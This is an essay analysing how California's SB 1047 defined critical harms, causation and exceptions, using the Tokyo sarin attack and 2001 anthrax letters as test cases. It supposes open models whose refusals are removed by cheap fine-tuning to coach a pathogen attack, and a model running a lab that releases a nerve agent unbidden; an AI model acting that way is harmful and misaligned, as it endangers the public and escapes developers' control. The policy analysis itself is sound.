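On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth victim died of her injuries in 2020. Hospitals saw about 5,500 people. Doctors classed 17 of them as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderately ill, mostly with eye problems. Most of the others had slight symptoms or were simply frightened.

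The cult had made the sarin itself, so it had both created and used a chemical weapon. The attack must also have caused mass casualties, and "casualties" normally includes the injured. The deaths and the critical and severe cases total more than 50, and the moderate cases bring the total above 1,000. If only deaths counted, a developer could argue that the attack did not cause mass casualties. But the attack very probably meets the weapons clause, so a court would have little need for the catch-all.

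The anthrax letters are a harder case. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, who died in 2008 before any trial. The letters infected 22 people, 11 through the lungs and 11 through the skin, and five died. The spores were plainly a biological weapon, but 22 people are probably too few to be mass casualties, even if everyone who fell ill is counted.

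The financial damage was far greater in proportion. The Postal Service's Brentwood centre in Washington stayed closed for 26 months, and its clean-up alone cost about $130 million. In 2012, Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia estimated the total decontamination cost at roughly $320 million. An FBI estimate put the total damage above $1 billion. These figures fall on either side of $500 million, largely because they include different kinds of damage. If the $320 million is in the money of the time, inflation would bring it to around $550 million in 2024 prices.

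None of this counts under the weapons clause, which has no financial measure, so the letters could qualify only under the catch-all. The argument for including them is that two neighbouring items treat $500 million of damage as sufficient by itself, and a biological attack through the post is surely a grave harm to public safety. A developer would answer that the drafters required mass casualties in the specific item for biological weapons and left out the property-damage measure that the Future of Life Institute had asked for, so counting the cost under the catch-all would restore what they had left out.

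The case for including the letters is somewhat stronger. The weapons clause still has a purpose even if the catch-all can also cover weapons, because an attack with mass casualties qualifies automatically, while any other attack must be shown to be comparably severe. The legislature's failure to adopt one organisation's suggestion is weak evidence of what it wanted.

For a developer testing a model before release, the answer would have made little difference in the case of anthrax. Anyone who can produce fine, dry spores could spread them in a much deadlier way than by post, so a model that helped produce them would already pose a risk of mass casualties. The lack of a dollar figure in the weapons clause matters more for radiological weapons. A dirty bomb would probably kill few people beyond those hit by the blast, but decontaminating a city centre could easily cost more than $500 million.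 A model that could help build one might pose a serious financial risk but only a small risk of mass casualties, and its developer could have argued that the weapons clause did not require it to hold the model back.

The final item on crimes by a model might also cover the anthrax attack, because it includes aiding and abetting. A chatbot usually answers questions without any employee checking its replies, which could count as limited human oversight. If a human who gave the same help would have been an accomplice, $500 million of damage would be enough, regardless of the number of casualties. The developer could respond that the user was supervising the model, and that a human accomplice has to know what the main offender is planning. A model that answered an innocent-looking question about spores would not meet that knowledge requirement, but one that kept helping after the user had explained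 the plan might.

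## The first causal test: a harm "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model

A listed harm affected a developer only if it was connected to the developer's model. From February to June 2024, the definition of "hazardous capability" provided that connection. The California Legislature's February text defined the term as a covered model's capability "to be used to enable" a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

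The definition of "critical harm" only referred to the list and had no causal test of its own, so a chemical attack that killed hundreds of people was literally a critical harm even if nobody involved had used AI. The causal test applied through the developer's duties, most of which referred to hazardous capabilities. For example, a developer could not release a non-exempt model while there was an unreasonable risk that someone might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

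### The weapon maker with and without a model

A developer had to compare how hard a harm would be to cause with and without covered models. Suppose a group with a little university biology wants to grow a pathogen and spread it in a city. Without covered models, the group has textbooks, journal articles, search engines and smaller AI models. With one, it can also describe each failed experiment and get a diagnosis. If the group would probably give up without the diagnoses and succeed with them, the model has a hazardous capability. It does not have one if it only repeats the textbooks, because the task is then about as hard either way.

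The test therefore already excluded most information that people could easily find. Some people overlooked this. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, a spring 2024 essay sympathetic to the bill, mentions two prominent venture capitalists who spread the claim that open-source developers could be liable for "contraband knowledge" that was also available through Google.

The harm did not have to be impossible without the model, only "significantly more difficult" to cause. The bill did not explain how to measure difficulty. A model might halve the time it takes to build a weapon without making the weapon more likely to work, or make it more likely to work without saving time. The bill also did not specify whose difficulty mattered. An experienced weapons chemist might gain nothing from a model that could guide a student through the whole process. The student's gain was probably enough, because the definition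 concerned what people could use the model to do.

*Thoughts on SB 1047*, another essay by a supporter, proposed a more specific test for weapons. A capability would be hazardous if there was more than a 10 percent chance that it allowed a team of fewer than 20 people to kill over a million people in one incident. The team members would be committed and moderately competent, such as typical recent graduates of a top-50 American university. Developers would have known whom to recruit for their tests. But a million deaths is far more than "mass casualties" requires, and a model that could help with an attack like the one in Tokyo would have passed easily.

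The comparison assumed that a weapon maker had no access to any covered model, not just the one the developer was assessing. Otherwise, two companies with equally dangerous models could each have argued that the weapon maker would have used the other's. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* accepted this reasoning but argued that the test could become too broad. If covered models became ordinary office tools, almost everything would be harder without them, including the paperwork and purchasing for a weapons plot. The essay suggested ruling out only the covered models that were themselves hazardous.

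Wiener's 5 June text made a very similar change. The comparison was now with a world without any covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so that world still included models that developers had found safe. The timing is consistent with the essay having influenced the change, but no document connects the two. *Thoughts on SB 1047* had called the idea a reasonable but relatively unimportant improvement.

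It may have been more important than that, because models improve in steps. Suppose each generation cut the difficulty of building a weapon by 15 percent, and nobody considered 15 percent significant. The fifth generation would have cut the difficulty by more than half compared with a world without covered models, but by only 15 percent compared with an exempt fourth generation, so every generation could have qualified for an exemption in turn.

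The new wording was also circular, because whether a model had a hazardous capability depended on which models were exempt, and the exemption depended on having no hazardous capability. Read literally, the wording let a developer assume that its own model was exempt, leave it in the comparison world and conclude that it made no difference, though a court would surely have rejected that argument.

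Another edit on 5 June affected the comparison less visibly. Wiener deleted the performance test, so a small model that matched the largest ones of 2024 was no longer a covered model. It now counted, like textbooks and search engines, as help available in the comparison world. If it could coach a weapon maker, a much more expensive model offering the same help would no longer have made a significant difference. This is logical, but it means the bill could have covered fewer and fewer weapons risks as cheap models improved.

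### Capabilities that appear only after modification

Developers usually train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, but under the bill these refusals alone did not make a model safe. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it, for example by fine-tuning it, removing safeguards, giving it access to tools or data, or combining it with other software.

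The experts stood in for a weapon maker who might do the same, which is easiest when a company has published the model's weights. Their work might also require little training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with the amount of fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. OpenAI advised that 50 to 100 examples start to change a model's behaviour. The committee estimated those examples at about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training. A small amount of fine-tuning might stop a model from refusing questions about nerve agents, but it could hardly teach chemistry to a model that knew none.

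Critics objected that the extension had no upper limit, because almost any model can learn almost anything with enough extra training. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* reports that Nick Moran likened the bill's treatment of modified models to a rule against selling blank books. He imagined a developer who had taught its model nothing about chemistry or weapons, and a user who then fine-tuned it on a collection of chemical weapons manuals.

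The essay's reply relied on the causal test. If the user already has the manuals, the question is whether the fine-tuned model helps substantially more than the manuals do. If it does, and the fine-tuning was cheap, the original developer contributed most of what made the weapon easier to build. If the fine-tuning cost about as much as the original training, the model was like a blank book. This is a good answer to Moran's case, but the bill did not mention the cost of the modification.

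Both essays proposed a limit, and *Thoughts on SB 1047* suggested 25 percent of the original computation and cost. The 5 June text adopted 25 percent of the computation, but only to decide when a modified model became a new one. The definition of hazardous capability still set no limit on experts' modifications. A developer could have argued that retraining above the 25 percent threshold produced a new model, whose capabilities were someone else's responsibility.

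### The exemption built on the definition

The definition had its greatest practical effect through the "limited duty exemption", which Wiener renamed in April from "positive safety determination". To "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, a developer had to allow a margin for safety and for later modifications.

Before training, a developer could claim the exemption only by comparing its planned model with existing ones. Under the California Legislature's 16 April text, the planned model had to perform worse on all relevant benchmarks than an exempt model, or a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", and its general capability could be no greater than that model's. After training, the developer could claim the exemption based on its own tests.

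A developer decided for itself whether it qualified for the exemption, without needing anyone's approval, although Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* described the exemption as something a developer could apply for. The developer then sent a certificate, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer that made an honest mistake in a claim before training still complied with the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

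*Thoughts on SB 1047* predicted that many models would qualify for the exemption, because the next generation would probably exceed the computing threshold without having hazardous capabilities. It estimated that perhaps three organisations would have to test their models from scratch, while the rest could point to a stronger model that was already exempt.

Opponents often said the bill required developers to prove their models safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists this among the false claims about the bill. Developers did not have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would lead to catastrophe. By 5 June the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. Critics still had a point that the standard was difficult to meet, since Brookings itself acknowledged that it is hard to bring out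 everything a frontier model can do. If a model gave a developer no help with a pathogen during testing, the reason might only be that the developer had prompted it badly.

*Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the whole category of hazardous capability unreasonable and objected that model builders could be liable if someone used a model to do enough harm to meet the bill's definition. The causal test partly answers this objection, because a harm that was about as easy to cause without a covered model did not make a model hazardous. But a general-purpose model that was very useful to honest chemists could also be very useful to a weapon maker, and the definition did not weigh the benefits.

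### The catch-22 objection

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, argued that the bill required developers to decide whether a model was safe before training it, when they could only find out by training it. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop developers from training frontier models altogether.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee rejected the argument in April. The bill required a developer to assess whether it could make a safety determination, but did not require it to make one. A developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities could still train its model after securing it against theft and misuse, preparing a way to shut it down and writing a safety protocol. The committee expected most developers to be in this position.

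Two weeks later, Wiener's edits weakened the objection further by changing "shall determine" to "may determine". A developer could now skip the assessment and go straight to the precautions. The Chamber repeated the objection in June, changing only the name of the exemption. By then, its claim that a developer could not train a model until it had made a determination was plainly wrong. The privacy committee nevertheless quoted the letter with approval and agreed that developers were in an impossible position.

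A weaker version of the objection was fair. The bill separately banned training models that posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer had to judge a model before it existed. It could test smaller models and extrapolate, but capabilities do not always grow smoothly, and a model might become useful to a weapon maker sooner than the trend suggested. Still, the ban covered only unreasonable risks and did not require certainty.

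The June amendments deleted both this bar on training and the exemption. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) transcribes the hearing on 18 June, where the Chamber's witness, Ronak Daylami, remained strongly opposed. She welcomed the simpler structure but still objected to "impossible pre-training requirements", by which she now mostly meant the shutdown rule. She complained that the rule could apply to uses of a model that were not dangerous, and said that this was "not a risk-based approach". The exemption, though flawed, had been the bill's main way of relieving harmless models of the shutdown rule.

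### Why the Assembly committee dropped the test

The committee gave separate reasons for removing the exemption and the causal test. It removed the exemption partly because of the catch-22 and partly because the bill assumed that models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them from every duty. But the committee conceded in the same analysis that models of that size "may end up being completely harmless". To address this, it let the Frontier Model Division change the computing thresholds from 2027, which would free a whole class of models from the bill's duties at once instead of one model at a time.

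*Thoughts on SB 1047* added a note regretting the exemption's removal, which it said made the bill more costly without improving safety. That is probably true of models that were in fact harmless. But the exemption relied on the developer's own tests, and under the April text, developers did not have to report the theft of an exempt model's weights. If the tests had missed an ability to help with weapons, the state might never have learned that someone had stolen the model.

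The committee's first complaint about the definition was that the bill used two terms, "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", for one idea. The committee was right that a single term was simpler, but the two were not quite synonyms, because a capability is a property of a model and a harm is an event.

The other complaint was that the causal test excluded too much. The committee saw it as an exemption for harms that were no harder to cause without a covered model. Its example was the robot on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not have covered because the model's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". Wiener and the bill's sponsors said the test was meant only to exclude information easily found elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore replaced it with an exception for harm from publicly accessible information.

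| Text | Comparison | Modification by outside experts | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | World without any covered model | Counts towards hazardous capability | Developer must assess whether it can make a positive safety determination |
| 16 April | Unchanged | Unchanged | Renamed limited duty exemption; assessment optional |
| 5 June | World without non-exempt covered models | Unchanged | Developer needs "reasonable assurance" |
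| 20 June | None; a covered model or derivative must have "caused or enabled" the harm | Developer's tests must assess the risks of modification | None |

Wiener accepted the changes at the hearing. He named the removal of the limited duty exemption and of the outside guidance that developers had to follow, and stopped there because the committee's analysis already listed the rest. His opening remarks did not mention the causal test. He told members that developers would have to look for "a concrete risk" of catastrophe, not a remote or theoretical one, and gave nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as his first examples.

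### What the change did to weapons cases

The robot example is weaker than it seems, even for the item it concerns, which covered damage by a model acting autonomously. A person with a knife does not cause that kind of harm, so the proper comparison was with other ways of getting a robot to attack people, which might be very difficult without a covered model. Still, the committee's reading was possible, and it said only that the bill "might not" cover the robot. It would have been right if a smaller model could control the robot equally well.

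The example has little to do with weapons of mass destruction, but a similar problem could arise in the unusual case where a model running an automated laboratory makes and releases a nerve agent without being told to. On the committee's reading, the test might have excluded this attack if the laboratory's own chemists could have made the agent. The more common fear is that a model will help people who could not otherwise make a weapon, and the test measured that kind of help.

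Dropping the "significantly more difficult" test removed a useful filter. Suppose a group of trained chemists who already know how to make sarin use a model to translate emails from suppliers and keep their accounts. The new exception for publicly accessible information would not cover the translations. Under the old test, this help would hardly have mattered, because the chemists could have managed without it. Under the June text, someone could argue that the model had "enabled" the attack. A developer could reply that the risk from ordinary translation was not unreasonable, but its argument would have been stronger after August, when the drafters changed "enabled" to "materially enabled".

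The old test was also stricter than the new exception when a model turned scattered public facts into a plan that a beginner could follow. The weapon might have been significantly more difficult to build without the model. The model would then have had a hazardous capability, even though every fact in the plan was public.

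## From "enabled" to "materially enabled"

In June, the Assembly's privacy committee replaced the old comparison with a direct link between the harm and the model. The June text of the bill defined a critical harm as a listed harm "caused or enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative". The wording in the enrolled bill is "caused or materially enabled".

A model that runs an automated laboratory and releases a nerve agent without instructions has "caused" the harm, while one that coaches a person who then releases the agent has "enabled" it. "Materially" qualifies only "enabled", so it applies to the more common fear, that a model will help someone build a weapon.

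The drafters added "materially" to the definition in August. The July digest on Plural still has "cause or enable", and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the same wording that month. On 15 August the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* announced the change and said an updated text would follow within days. The next print is dated 19 August. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) compares the enrolled bill with a slightly earlier text, probably that of 22 August, which already includes "materially". The drafters therefore most likely added the word on 19 August.

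### What "materially" adds

The bill does not define "enabled" or "materially". "Enable" can mean to make something possible, and on that strict reading even the June text excluded trivial help. But people also use "enable" loosely for any assistance, even translating a supplier's emails. "Materially" rules out the loose reading by requiring that the help made a real difference.

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, has long dealt with the same question. Under its basic "but-for" test, conduct causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. California juries usually apply a "substantial factor" test, under which the conduct must have contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way but need not be the only cause. In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

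"Materially enabled" resembles the substantial factor test. If a group already has a working method for making sarin and a model saves it an afternoon of reading, the model has not materially enabled the attack. But a model that finds out why every batch has failed has materially enabled it, even though the group also needed money and a laboratory.

Material enablement is harder to judge when a model improves the odds of an attack succeeding. Suppose a group would have had a 40 percent chance of success without a model and has a 60 percent chance with it. If the attack succeeds, the probability that the model made the difference is 20/60, or one in three, assuming the model never spoils an attempt that would have worked without it. A strict but-for test, applied on the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", would not count the model as a cause unless it had more than doubled the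 group's chances. A court could still reasonably call a rise from 40 to 60 percent a material contribution. The question is easier before release because the developer has to judge a risk, and the extra 20 points are part of it.

### The combined-software and developer-conduct exceptions

The June definition had only one exception, for publicly accessible information. The enrolled bill has two more, and both depend on material contribution.

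Under the combined-software exception, harm from a model combined with another program does not count unless the model materially contributed to that program's ability to cause or materially enable the harm. If a specialised chemistry program designs a new nerve agent and a connected chatbot only turns the results into a report, the combination has helped create a weapon, but the chatbot's developer should not be responsible for what the chemistry program did.

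The exception is badly worded for the reverse case, in which the chatbot supplies the weapon instructions and the other software merely displays them. The chatbot has contributed nothing to the display program's ability to do harm, so the exception, read literally, would apply. A court would almost certainly have limited it to cases in which the other software supplied the harmful capability.

The developer-conduct exception excludes harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. It matters mainly when somebody else has changed the model. Otherwise, if a model materially enabled an attack, the company that created it would normally have done so too. But if a user trains a harmless copy on secret weapons manuals, the altered copy may materially enable an attack to which the original contributed very little. The exception addresses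 the "blank book" complaint that critics had made about the February text.

In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, writing for one of the sponsors, explained the change with the example of a bad actor who makes a safe model highly dangerous. He wrote that ordinary tort law would not hold the developer responsible if that person could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily and access to the developer's model did not help. The amendment, he wrote, clarified that the bill was not meant to override that standard. Neither the overview nor the sponsors' section-by-section guide mentions the combined-software exception.

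That guide, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, says that under the developer-conduct exception, judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a but-for cause, or whether the malicious actor could "have just caused the harm anyway". This question is broader than Calvin's because it covers every other route to the weapon, including a rival company's model.

Suppose two companies have published equally capable models and a weapon maker uses the first. He could have used the second, so under the guide's test neither company's release would be a but-for cause. The February test avoided this result by comparing the attack with a world that had no covered models. The enrolled bill's exception for public information also does not count what other covered models can supply, but the developer-conduct exception has no such limit. The text does not settle whether a company could use this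 excuse, though a court would probably have rejected it, since accepting it would let every company point to its competitors.

### Misuse by other people

These changes at least partly answered a complaint opponents had made since the spring. The California Chamber of Commerce, which wanted the malicious user to be liable, argued that developers could not foresee every misuse, "let alone block" it. The Chamber also argued that the risk of liability would discourage innovation.

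The complaint was strongest for open models. The 5 June text required developers of non-exempt models to have reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using a model to create a derivative that causes a critical harm. A company that lets the public download its weights can hardly do that. The privacy committee deleted this wording, but its replacement still required reasonable safeguards to prevent derivatives from causing critical harms.

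The committee addressed only the Chamber's complaint about the shutdown rule, by excluding derivatives outside the developer's control from that rule. But it also raised the wider problem. Someone else could fine-tune a model with nearly a third of its original computation before becoming responsible for it, so the first developer had to guarantee the model's safety through all of that extra training. According to the California Legislature's analysis, "It is not clear that this is possible." The remedy was the adjustable threshold, which could not change before 2027.

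The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also objected, writing to Wiener on 2 August that the bill as drafted would hinder innovation and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Wiener announced his amendments two weeks later, but the timing alone does not show that the letter influenced them.

The Chamber overstated its case when it described liability as "automatically defaulting" to the developer. Under both the June text and the final one, the Attorney General had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules, not just that someone had misused its model. Tort law can also hold someone liable for harm that another person intended. For example, a quarry that leaves dynamite in an unlocked shed can be liable to the people a thief injures with it, because the lock was supposed to prevent theft.

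The Chamber was right that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, but the bill covered only a few kinds of catastrophe, and a developer can test whether its model helps with a pathogen or a nerve agent. Uses that a developer can foresee but cannot block after releasing the weights are harder to deal with. By the bill's logic, the developer should not release the weights if the risk is unreasonable. The phrase "materially enabled" reduced the number of cases in which an open developer should withhold them, but it did not remove the conflict between the bill and open release.

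### Anthropic's letters

Anthropic took a position between the Chamber's and the sponsors'. In its July letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood but would support it if the Legislature adopted all of the company's proposed amendments.

It rejected the idea that only the user should answer for misuse. It argued that courts rightly do not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But developers can train AI systems to refuse to take part in destruction, so it argued that they have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. The argument works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. It is weaker for an open model, whose users can train the refusals away, although the developer still chooses whether to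 publish the model.

Under Anthropic's main proposal, a company would publish a safety protocol, but the state would not dictate its content. If a catastrophe occurred and the protocol fell short of best practices in a way that "materially contributed" to it, the company would share liability, even if a downstream user had helped cause the catastrophe.

The phrase looks like the August wording, but in Anthropic's proposal a defect in the protocol had to contribute to the catastrophe, while in the enrolled definition the model has to enable it. Anthropic asked for two changes to the definition of critical harm, both listed among its minor requests, and neither added "materially". One was to exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives, so that a company would not be liable for the government's authorised use of force. The other was to delete the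 "vague catch-all".

| Request in Anthropic's July letter | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harm | Not in the definition; the developer's duties give way where they strictly conflict with a federal contract |
| Delete the catch-all | Kept |
| Make the quality of the safety protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted, as one of four factors |
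| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted: penalties for developers' safety breaches require harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General can seek a court order earlier |
| Treat fine-tuning as a new model above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, together with a computing threshold |

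The first request would have mattered for weapons because the weapons clause also covers governments. A developer whose model helped an American military operation use a chemical or nuclear weapon would have had to rely on the federal-contract rule, which suspends only the duties that conflict with the contract and does not change what counts as a critical harm.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Wiener said that the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The table supports this for enforcement and fine-tuning, but not for the definition.

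On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between Anthropic's own version and the original, and that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. It approved of making developers share responsibility for "foreseeable downstream risks" and of tying their liability to the quality of their protocols. It did not repeat its two requests about the definition. It was still concerned about audits, early court orders, the 72-hour reporting deadline, identity checks by cloud providers and the breadth of the whistleblower rules.

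### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The bill separately set how hard a developer must work to prevent critical harms, and that standard also became easier to meet. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* notes that Wiener had already relaxed the test for the old exemption to "reasonable assurance". The June committee kept that phrase for the safety protocol, which had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. In August, Wiener replaced this requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model.

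"Assurance" describes how confident a developer can be about the result, while "care" describes what the developer does. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Suppose a company hires good biologists to test its model, follows the best methods available and finds no dangerous ability, but users later discover one. Under the June wording, the Attorney General could have argued that the protocol never gave reasonable assurance, since it missed the danger. Under the August wording, the company would have a good defence if a sensible developer would have tested the same way.

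Calvin gave much the same reason for the change, writing that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi's commentary on the amended bill, concludes that nobody "ever has to 'prove' anything". That is a fair description of the legal standard, though a developer without good test records would struggle to show that it had been careful.

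The enrolled bill names four considerations for judging reasonable care, all "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compares with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models
- the rigour of the developer's work on the risks of critical harm

The comparison with other companies is "not conclusive", so it would not protect a developer merely because the whole industry was careless. Tort law likewise does not accept common practice as a complete defence. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists adherence to the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, as an element of reasonable care, but the enrolled bill only requires developers to "consider" the agency's guidance.

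The new standard of care did not apply to every rule. The ban on release applied whenever there was an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it did not mention care. So a developer that tested carefully but missed a danger could, in theory, have met its duty of care and still broken the ban. A court could have avoided this by judging the risk on what a careful developer would have known at the time.

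The enrolled bill also did not limit the application of other laws, and Californians already had a duty to use ordinary care. Victims of an attack that fell under one of the exceptions to "critical harm" could still have sued the developer for negligence.

### The testing clause that kept the old wording

The enrolled bill qualifies "enabling" with "materially" in some provisions but not others. A developer's testing procedure must evaluate whether a covered model or its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm, while the protections in the same protocol are meant to guard against "causing or materially enabling" one. The law firm Pillsbury repeats both phrases in its summary without commenting on the difference.

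The verb in the testing clause probably makes little difference, because "critical harm" already means a harm that a covered model or derivative has caused or materially enabled. If the only model involved in an attack gave trivial help, there is no critical harm to test for.

The wording could make a difference when an attacker uses two models. Suppose one company's model solves the main problem in making a pathogen, and another company's model translates the shipping documents. The first model's help makes the attack a critical harm, and the second model has arguably "enabled" it, loosely speaking. A strict reading of the clause would require the second company to test for such minor help, though the ban on release would not stop it from publishing the model. An independent auditor, who had to check compliance with the whole section, might have asked about that testing.

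The difference in wording is more likely an oversight than a deliberate choice. "Causing or enabling" is the wording of the June text, and the separate assessment that a developer must make before release says "causing or materially enabling". However, courts often presume that lawmakers who use different words mean different things, and it makes some sense for a law to require testing for more than it prohibits.

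### An open model with its safeguards removed

Suppose a company uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, at a cost of $150 million, and publishes the weights. A stranger with a biology degree downloads them and spends $2,000 on extra training that stops the model from refusing dangerous requests. He describes his failed attempts to grow a pathogen, and the model explains the failures with information he could not have found elsewhere. He releases the pathogen and kills 200 people.

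Under the February text, the model had a hazardous capability even before the stranger modified it. The definition also covered abilities that appear only after outside experts remove the safeguards, and the attack would have been significantly more difficult without a covered model. The company therefore could not properly have claimed an exemption. It also could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of someone using that capability, and the risk was plain if anyone could remove the refusals for $2,000.

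The June text leads to the same answer in fewer steps. The attack is a critical harm because the stripped copy, a covered model derivative, enabled it. The company would have broken the ban on release if the risk was unreasonable, and its protocol should have given reasonable assurance against such a harm.

Under the final text, the attack is still a critical harm, since the diagnoses materially enabled it and the company's release gave the stranger access to the model. Whether the company is at fault then depends mainly on its testing. If it tested only the version that refuses, it did not take reasonable care, because the bill expressly required it to assess the risks of later modifications. If it also removed the refusals, gave the model to biology graduates and found that it did not help them significantly, it probably took reasonable care.

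Changing the facts separates the three versions more clearly:

| What the model contributed | February | June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that the stranger could not get elsewhere | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Only translations of suppliers' emails | Does not count | Arguably counts | Does not count |
| Little of its own; the stranger trained it on secret manuals | Counts only if the tuned model helps much more than the manuals | Probably counts | Probably does not count |
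| Diagnoses that a rival's open covered model would also have given | Counts | Counts | Probably counts, but the company could contest it |

The final text's $10 million condition for fine-tuned derivatives literally excludes the stranger's $2,000 version, so the company could argue that neither its covered model nor a derivative enabled the attack. The better answer is that the covered model materially enabled the harm, because the copy got its knowledge of biology from it. If the stranger had removed the refusals by editing the weights directly, without new training data, the copy would have been a derivative whatever it cost. The drafters can hardly have meant the company's liability to depend on which method he chose.

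## The exception for publicly accessible information

SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" excluded harm from information that people could get without the model. For example, a pathogen attack carried out with information from a model would not have been a critical harm if the attacker could have found the same information in a library.

The exception applied to every listed harm but mattered most for weapons. Chemists and biologists have published much of the science needed to make weapons, usually for unrelated purposes, and developers train AI models on that literature. A developer that tests a large model will almost always find that it can output dangerous information, so the developer has to work out what the model adds to publicly accessible sources.

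The exception's effect depends on the weapon. Governments keep the details of nuclear weapon design secret, so the exception could not cover a model that worked them out. A group using the model would still need enriched uranium or plutonium. Almost all the science needed for a dirty bomb is already public. The exception's wording matters most for chemical and biological weapons, because the literature on them is large and open but hard for non-specialists to use.

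### From the June wording to the August wording

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as printed on 5 June, had no exception for public information, but its "significantly more difficult" test served the same purpose indirectly. Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the test and added a one-sentence exception for information that is "otherwise publicly accessible". The Legislature made that sentence much more specific in the enrolled bill.

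| Part of the exception | 20 June | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the information and the harm | "caused or enabled" | "caused or materially enabled" |
| Whose output it covers | A covered model's | A covered model's or a derivative's |
| Who must be able to get the information | Not specified | "an ordinary person", "reasonably" |
| Where the information must be available | Not specified | "sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative" |

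The change in the second row helped developers of open models. The bill counted even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. Read literally, the June exception therefore did not protect a company when a downloaded copy of its model output information from a textbook.

The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* announced the limit to an ordinary person, so the drafters most likely added it in the 19 August print. The rest of the final wording was probably in place by then too, because thezvi's guide quotes all of it, and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047: What You Need to Know*, which recommends that guide, gives 19 August as the date of the latest text.

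The limit on sources is harder to date. The overview does not mention it, which would make sense if the drafters had already added it on 3 July. But the overview also omits the combined-software exception, so the limit's absence is weak evidence for that date.

### Section 230 and information from other AI models

The privacy committee called its own wording "imperfect" and gave two reasons. It also recorded Wiener's promise to work on a "narrow exemption" for the information that models produce. The origin of the August edits is therefore better documented than that of most changes to the definition, although there is no record that the committee proposed the final wording.

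One of the committee's doubts about its exception was that it would give advanced AI some of the protection of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Under Section 230, websites are generally not liable for what their users post, and search engines are generally not liable for the pages they find. Applying this protection to AI would extend it considerably, because a chatbot composes its own answers instead of displaying what somebody else wrote. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect content that an AI generates. The June exception covered public information regardless of who had composed the answer.

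The comparison with Section 230 is loose because Section 230 blocks many lawsuits completely, while the exception only excluded certain harms from SB 1047 and left ordinary negligence claims open.

The final text kept this protection but limited it to information an ordinary person could reasonably get. A model could still repeat a popular web page about a poison without creating a risk of critical harm. This limit seems sensible, because requiring a company to guard against answers that a search engine shows in seconds would make its model less useful to honest users and hardly slow down a weapon maker.

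The committee was also concerned that information found online might have come from another advanced AI. Under the June wording, two companies with equally dangerous chatbots could each have cited the other's as a public source, a problem the February test had avoided. The final text addressed this concern by excluding covered models and their derivatives as sources.

The exception is less clear when a user copies a covered model's advice onto a public forum and a second company's model repeats it. The "source" could be the forum, where a reader finds the advice, or the model that produced it. The second reading is better, since the committee had complained about this kind of information. However, it would be hard to prove that a model was the source, because a forum post rarely shows whether a person or a model wrote it.

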